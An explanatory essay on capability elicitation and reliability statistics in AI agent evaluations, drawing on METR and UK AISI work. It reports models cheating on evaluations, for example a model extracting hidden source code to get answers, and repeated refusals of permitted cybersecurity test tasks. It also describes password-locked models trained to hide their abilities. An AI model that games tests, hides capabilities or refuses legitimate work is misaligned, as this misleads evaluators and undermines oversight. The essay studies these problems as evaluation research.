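METR recommends improving the prompt and harness on a set of development tasks, then measuring the result on different test tasks. Suppose an agent fails a test task because it overlooks a log file, and the evaluator adds "check the log files" to the prompt. The agent passes on the next attempt, but the evaluator has told it where to find the answer. If the evaluator had added this advice after watching failures on development tasks, an improvement on the test tasks would be better evidence that the advice is useful in general.

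If new kinds of failure keep appearing, the evaluator can stop tuning after addressing the five most important causes. If the agent then does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, METR treats this as a sign that the tuning fits the development tasks too closely, and suggests also testing a less tuned version in case the tuning has lowered the test score.

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, whereas in most benchmarks the temptation is to discard failures. METR warns that excluding or repeating runs should not lower the total score, and it treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming.

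METR hadn't yet used the guidelines for a full evaluation when it wrote them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month, but it expected that finding and correcting failures would take a lot of work.

METR has since checked whether its own harnesses understate what models can do. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's default harnesses with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Neither product outperformed the defaults with the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's simpler harnesses were therefore probably not limiting those models on its software tasks, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a reason not to assume the same elsewhere.

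### Budgets at UK AISI and thresholds at OpenAI

UK AISI's July 2025 protocol includes a checklist. Researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, look for glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly and try a range of prompting techniques. They also record failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The institute has since focused on how much text an agent may read and write before the evaluator stops it. This limit is usually measured in tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks in a cybersecurity suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens per task. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

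UK AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out. It now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the results have levelled off. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so extra tokens don't inflate every score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a score may level off because extra computing doesn't help or because the test setup prevents the model from using it. To help agents use larger budgets, AISI gave them a tool for compressing their history, much like the one OpenAI considered missing from the official ARC-AGI-3 harness.

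Developers usually have to turn results like these into a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which leads to extra safeguards. It concludes that none of the three reaches High in AI self-improvement. Under-elicitation can wrongly leave a model below a threshold but can't wrongly push it over one, so the conclusion about self-improvement depends more on how hard the testers tried than the High classifications do. Unlike a classification alone, a curve like UK AISI's would show whether performance was still rising at the largest budget.

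### Reading 6,390 transcripts

To find out why agents fail, someone has to read the transcripts of what they did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times. In each exercise, the agent had to find a hidden string of text called a flag.

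The harness used a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. If a reply contained no action, the software sent a message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. This message is an intervention that stabilises the model, but it was part of the design and UK AISI disclosed it.

The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the exercises at least once. UK AISI labels the models by developer (A or B) and age instead of naming them. The transcripts showed several faults behind the scores.

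| Fault | Models | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing over and over for almost the entire attempt | B4 | About 30% of attempts |
| Refusing at least once with a stock apology | B5 | 10% of attempts |
| Triggering a usage-policy warning | B5 | 31% of attempts |
| Declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do | B1, B2, B3 | 20 to 60% of messages on ten unsolved exercises |
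| Replying without using a tool | B1, B2, B3 | More than 25% of messages |

B4 often typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A3 and A4 rarely used their private reasoning, even though the researchers had set it to "high".

How much B4's refusals lowered its score depends on how they were spread across attempts and exercises. UK AISI counts an exercise as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving the exercise (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, its success rate per attempt falls to 7% and its chance of solving the exercise to 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). But if it refuses the same exercises every time, it scores zero on them no matter how capable it is.

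Giving up is harder to interpret than refusing. A model may declare a task impossible because it has run out of ideas, in which case telling it to persevere wouldn't help. A1 ended one attempt with a long letter to "My dearest friend", explaining that it lacked access to the program it was supposed to examine. The evaluator has to check the environment to find out whether the program was missing, which would be a fault in the test, or the agent had overlooked it.

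UK AISI says it doesn't know whether fixing these faults would have raised the scores, though it thinks B4 might have done much better. It also ran its more detailed scans on only some of the transcripts. The institute recommends that evaluators look for signs that a test has gone wrong, check by more than one method and publish what they find.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Transcripts can also reveal successes that an agent didn't earn. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

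METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

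To estimate the horizon, METR runs a model around eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 11.3 hours and β = 1, the model would succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 34-hour tasks.

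Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
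|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different answers. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that takes an expert 16 hours. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 75% if cheating counts as success. With β = 1 and no other tasks, the horizons would be 5.3, 16 and 48 hours.

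Discarding the doubtful attempts is not neutral, because it assumes that without cheating the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the attempts that were kept. If the model cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the estimated time horizon too long. Doing so also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable.

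Counting cheating as failure assumes the opposite, that none of those attempts would have succeeded honestly. This underestimates the model's ability if it sometimes cheats just because cheating is quicker. The rule sensibly avoids rewarding shortcuts, but it gives the lowest of the three figures, so it isn't the cautious choice in a safety test. Counting cheating as success treats finding an answer key as the same as doing the work.

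Another option is to close the loophole and run Sol again. METR's 2024 guidelines allow an evaluator to alter and rerun a task if a clear bug makes it differ from its specification. The rerun would show directly whether Sol could do the task honestly, though Sol might find another loophole.

The evaluator may also affect how often a model cheats. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of tasks can change the rate, which makes it difficult to compare tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, and the older GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1%. UK AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It can't rely on asking the models, which described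 their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which is more severe than High. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion relies partly on the developer's evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

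### Whose help should the test include?

Evaluators usually justify elicitation by arguing that their help should match what a plausible user could supply. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. A novice with a chat app, a programmer who can build a harness and a well-funded group may each reach a different maximum performance with the same model, so evaluators need to report which of these users the test imitates.

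Without that limit, a test can measure the evaluator as well as the model, as with the guided proofs in First Proof. Suppose a security specialist watches an agent work and tells it at each stage which of five leads to pursue. The agent finds the flag, but with advice a novice could not have given.

An evaluator who imitates one ordinary user will still underestimate what a large population can do. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would discover a prompt that makes a dangerous task possible. Among a million users, about 100 would find it, but an evaluator who tried 100 prompts with the same odds would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. A skilled user can also publish a prompt or harness that novices may be able to copy and use without any expertise, though live advice from a specialist is harder to copy. An evaluator can therefore reasonably put great skill into a prompt or harness,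 as long as it is fixed before the test and contains nothing specific to the test tasks.

Developers have objected that such tests are unrepresentative. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes Anthropic describing one UK AISI evaluation, which ran without the usual safeguards, as "deliberately permissive". OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The test can still be sound if both descriptions are accurate, because a test without safeguards estimates what the model could do if someone got around them. The developer needs a separate test of how well the safeguards work.

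METR suggests, but does not strictly require, a test of whether an evaluator's elicitation is good enough. Researchers train a model to hide its abilities unless it receives a password, then run the whole evaluation without the password. If the score falls well below the model's known ability, the evaluation has missed some of what the model can do.

### A maximum is neither a typical result nor a ceiling

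Even after careful elicitation, the highest score is only the best result anyone has achieved so far. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance, but doesn't expect them to rule out another team doing so by trying 100 strategies. It recommends having another team try, and adding a safety margin to the result.

The elicited maximum is also a poor guide to everyday performance. UK AISI estimated the task length at which current leading models succeed 80% of the time on its cybersecurity exercises. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The lower estimate is more relevant to a company that gives its agents the smaller budget, while a regulator worried about well-funded attackers needs the higher one. Neither figure means that an agent can work unattended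 for that long, and METR (2026) warns against reading its own time horizons this way.

A hands-off score has the opposite limitation. If customers use B4 the way UK AISI did, its refusals are part of its typical performance, and a test of everyday use should count them. But someone with a stolen and modified copy might not encounter those refusals, so the score isn't an upper limit on what B4 could help that person do.

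## How an evaluator's help changes measured stability

Help from an evaluator can raise a model's average score and can also make the model appear more stable than it is. Anyone who plans to use a model repeatedly or leave it working alone needs to know how much of its measured stability came from the evaluator.

Stability can mean three things. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on planning the nut-free dinner. The model is stable across repeated runs if the menu is safe every time the evaluator sends the same request. It is stable across rewordings if the menu is also safe when the evaluator writes "one of us can't eat nuts" instead of "nut allergy". It is stable over the length of a task if the menu is still safe after 60 messages about wine and seating. A model that starts including nuts at message 40 in every conversation is stable across runs but unstable over the length of the task.

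| Stability | Help that inflates it |
|---|---|
| Across repeated runs | Setting the temperature to 0, restarting stalled runs and keeping only the last attempt, rescuing runs that go wrong |
| Across rewordings | Dropping wordings that confuse the model, explaining the request when the model misreads it, tidying every rewording into standard English |
| Over the length of a task | Repeating earlier instructions, summarising the history, correcting a slip before the agent builds on it |

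Laban and Hayashi's "unreliability", the gap between a good and a bad run, measures only the stability of repeated runs.

### Catching slips in a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step an agent has a 2% chance of making a slip that ruins the run. If the evaluator catches and repairs a share c of the slips, the agent's chance of finishing is

(1 − 0.02 × (1 − c))¹⁰⁰

Without help, the agent succeeds 13% of the time. It succeeds 37% of the time if the evaluator catches half the slips, and 82% of the time if the evaluator catches nine in ten. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time grows from 34 steps without help to 69 and 346 steps at those two levels of help.

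The evaluator can produce this effect without stepping in often. When it catches nine slips in ten, successful runs contain an average of 1.8 rescues, and only about 16% contain none. A reader told that the agent succeeded 82% of the time, with help at fewer than 2% of the steps, might well conclude wrongly that it barely needed the help.

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk of a slip, that one slip doesn't make another more likely, and that the evaluator is equally likely to catch each one. In practice, slips probably cluster, because some tasks are harder than others and one misunderstanding can cause several mistakes in a row. In the table, the average stays at two slips per 100 steps, but the way they occur changes.

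| How slips occur | None caught | Half caught | Nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| Only in half of the runs, at 4% per step | 51% | 57% | 83% |
| In bursts of five, and the evaluator has to catch each one | 67% | 68% | 85% |
| In bursts of five, and catching the first prevents the rest | 67% | 82% | 96% |

When slips cluster, more runs succeed without help, because several slips in one run ruin only that run. Clustering also makes repairing slips one at a time almost useless, since an evaluator who catches each slip half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five in a burst. Correcting the misunderstanding behind the burst helps much more, even if it takes only one sentence.

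### Does the risk stay constant?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a similar model for real agents, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a person would need. With this constant hazard rate, the agent's success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

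METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a larger difference, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Agents therefore failed on fairly short tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would predict. Toby Ord, who had proposed the half-life model, has since concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

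That conclusion may be premature. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a falling hazard and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve. In the second row of the table above, the risk never changes within a run. But as the runs at 4% risk fail, a growing share of the remaining runs have no risk, so the overall hazard appears to fall. Running each task repeatedly can separate the two explanations.

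Help could also produce a falling hazard. An evaluator might let an agent fail in the first hour but rescue it on the third day, when there is more work to lose. To rule this out, an analyst needs to know when each intervention happened.

Success generally declines on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 attempts and found that their average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The decline depended on the kind of work. On tasks that involved extracting structured data, a related score fell by only 0.03, so the time a person needs for a task isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for an agent.

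### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues' measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It's easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of them does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass^k = pᵏ

A modest bias in average success can become a large one in pass^k. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulated customers, about 1.2 times as high. If every task had the same success rate, pass^4 would be 16% (0.636⁴) with people and 37% (0.778⁴) with the simulated customers, more than twice as high. Pass^8 would be 3% and 13%, a fivefold difference.

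However, tasks differ in difficulty, so an evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall average to the power of k gives too low a figure when success rates vary. The examples below all have the same two averages, 63.6% and 77.8%.

| Success rates across tasks | pass^4 at 63.6% | pass^4 at 77.8% |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every task | 16% | 37% |
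| Every task always succeeds or always fails | 64% | 78% |
| Half the tasks stay at 95%, and help raises the rest from 32% to 61% | 41% | 47% |
| Half the tasks stay at 57%, and help raises the rest from 70% to 98% | 17% | 52% |

The same 14-point rise in average success can therefore add either 6 or 35 points to pass^4. Help has the largest effect on tasks that the agent already completes fairly often, because with help it may almost never fail them. If the agent's success rate on a task rises from 32% to 61%, it is still likely to fail at least once in four attempts. An evaluator can't correct a biased pass^k using only the bias in the average.

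Evaluators also have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. For a task with c successes in n runs, Kirgis and colleagues use

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, only one of the five possible groups of four contains no failure, so the task's pass^4 is 20%. The task's pass^5 is 0%. If the evaluator had quietly rescued the failed run, both figures would be 100%.

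### Analysing runs in which someone stepped in

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient in a five-year trial moves abroad after two years. They know only that the patient survived the first two years, so they count the patient only up to the move, which statisticians call censoring.

An evaluator can treat agents in the same way. If the evaluator makes an avoidable rescue, the unaided run counts as a failure at that point. If an outside fault such as a power cut stops the run, observation ends and the evaluator records neither success nor failure, because nobody knows whether the agent would have finished.

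Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on a 100-step task. Five runs finish without help. Three need an avoidable rescue, at steps 20, 50 and 80. Outside faults interrupt the other two at steps 30 and 60. The evaluator repairs all five of these runs, and all ten finish.

The standard method for censored data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together the share of runs that survive each failure. At step 20, nine of the ten runs survive. By step 50, one run has failed and a fault has stopped another, so eight remain and seven survive. By step 80, six remain and five survive. The estimated chance of finishing without a rescue is

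9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 = 66%

Counting all ten finished runs as successes would give 100%, and counting the two runs with outside faults as failures would give 50%. Discarding those two runs would give 62.5% and would ignore the 30 and 60 steps that the agent completed before the faults.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves for agents that can end an episode by making a claim. Episodes stop at step 20, where the analysis censors any run without a claim.

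Censoring works only if the faults are unrelated to how well the agent was doing. A power cut is usually unrelated, but a crash that the agent caused is not, and censoring that run would remove a failure from the count. The estimate also depends on how long the evaluator waits before stepping in. Someone who steps in after two minutes of confusion will record failures in runs where the agent might have recovered by itself, so the evaluator should set a waiting time in advance, such as an hour.

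The iPhone app experiment had four interventions with outside causes and one avoidable rescue, when the agent lost its credentials. Treating the four as pauses is more useful than the strictest reading, which counts nothing after the first one for or against the agent and so discards most of a ten-day run. This assumes that restarting a program or approving a login didn't make the agent's remaining work easier. With the pauses set aside, the unaided run ends in failure at the lost credentials. A report can give that result and also count the published app as a success with one avoidable rescue.

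### What one success establishes

Even an unaided success would have been weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would succeed on a single attempt one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. The published app supports this bound only for an agent with people available to help. For the unaided agent, the one failure rules out only success rates above 95%.

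If all n attempts succeed, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is

0.05^(1/n)

Three successes in three attempts give a lower bound of 37%, and ten in ten give 74%. An evaluator would need 59 straight successes to show that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time. At about $1,000 a run, that would cost $59,000 for the app experiment. The bound also holds only if the evaluator would have published a failure. If ten teams try the same task and only the one that succeeds writes about it, readers see one success in one attempt instead of one in ten.

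Kapoor and colleagues recommend also reporting measures that reflect effort where possible, such as the success rate per dollar or pass@k for a large k. These give readers some idea of how many attempts a success might take, but neither shows whether the agent would succeed every time.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups.

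| Group | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, types of action, order of actions, and costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without technical faults, changes in data formats, and rewordings |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results |

These groups cover repeated runs and rewordings, but none of the measures tracks how reliability changes as a task gets longer. The researchers leave that for future work.

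They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistants that search the web and work with files, and at each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Results still varied between runs of the same task, even with recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Most models handled technical faults and changes in data formats well, but rewordings caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to a different web search, whereas τ-bench allows fewer ways to go wrong. Newer models are better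 at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at identifying which tasks they will fail.

The study doesn't test how an evaluator's help changes measured stability, but parts of its own setup make the results steadier. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, which they acknowledge may overstate reliability. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their normal randomness, which puts them at a disadvantage on consistency. The software also retried failed requests to a model up to three times.

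The test of technical faults may give the agent more help than it appears to. The researchers gave each call to a tool or service a 20% chance of a fault. In their published pseudocode, the software that creates the fault also retries the call, with a 30% chance of success on the first try, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, would reach the agent. If the actual code works the same way, the high scores for coping with faults partly measure the software's retries.

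Rescues would distort the measure of consistent results in a less obvious way. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²

An evaluator's help can make a fairly good agent look more stable and one that always fails look less stable. An agent that succeeds in all five runs gets a stability score of 1, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04, but if the evaluator rescues the two failed runs, the score rises to 1. If an agent fails every run and the evaluator rescues one, the score falls from 1 to 0.36.

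A model can be consistent because it consistently fails, so consistency scores are hard to interpret or compare between models without success rates. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, but consistent failure could explain part of the result. In *Beyond pass@1*, the four models with the highest success rates on very long tasks became much more variable as tasks grew longer. The other six showed little or no increase in variability because they failed uniformly.

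Help can also shrink the apparent effect of rewording. The robustness score is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones scores 0.75. If an evaluator's help turns half of the failures into successes in both sets, the accuracies become 90% and 80%, and the score rises to 0.89, even though the agent is just as sensitive to wording as before.

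### When a faulty test makes a steady model look unstable

A test can also understate stability. Suppose an agent always completes a task when its tools work, but the test's database goes down at random in 10% of runs. The agent's measured success rate is 90%, and its pass^4, the chance that it succeeds in all of four attempts, is only 66%. Someone who reads just the scores would attribute the failures to the agent, even though the database caused all of them. An erratic grader or simulated user can have the same effect.

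A fault that occurs every time affects the measures differently. The τ-bench errors that Kirgis and colleagues found affected 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine had answers marked correct that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty ones. The researchers had started their search with tasks that agents almost always failed, so removing some of them was bound to raise the score. But they checked each task by hand and didn't remove any for difficulty alone.

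Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 faulty airline tasks identified by an earlier audit and compared the results with those from all 50. Accuracy rose, but consistency didn't reliably improve. The consistency formula probably explains why. If a task's answer key is wrong, a good agent fails the task every time and gets a perfect consistency score for it. Removing the task raises pass^5 and can lower measured consistency, although the agent hasn't changed.

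An evaluator can check whether the test environment is erratic by replaying a known correct sequence of actions, without a model, as many times as the agent will attempt the task. If the sequence fails in only some runs, the test is adding variation. If it fails in all of them, the task or its answer key is probably wrong. The evaluator should then repair the test and rerun every attempt, including those that succeeded.
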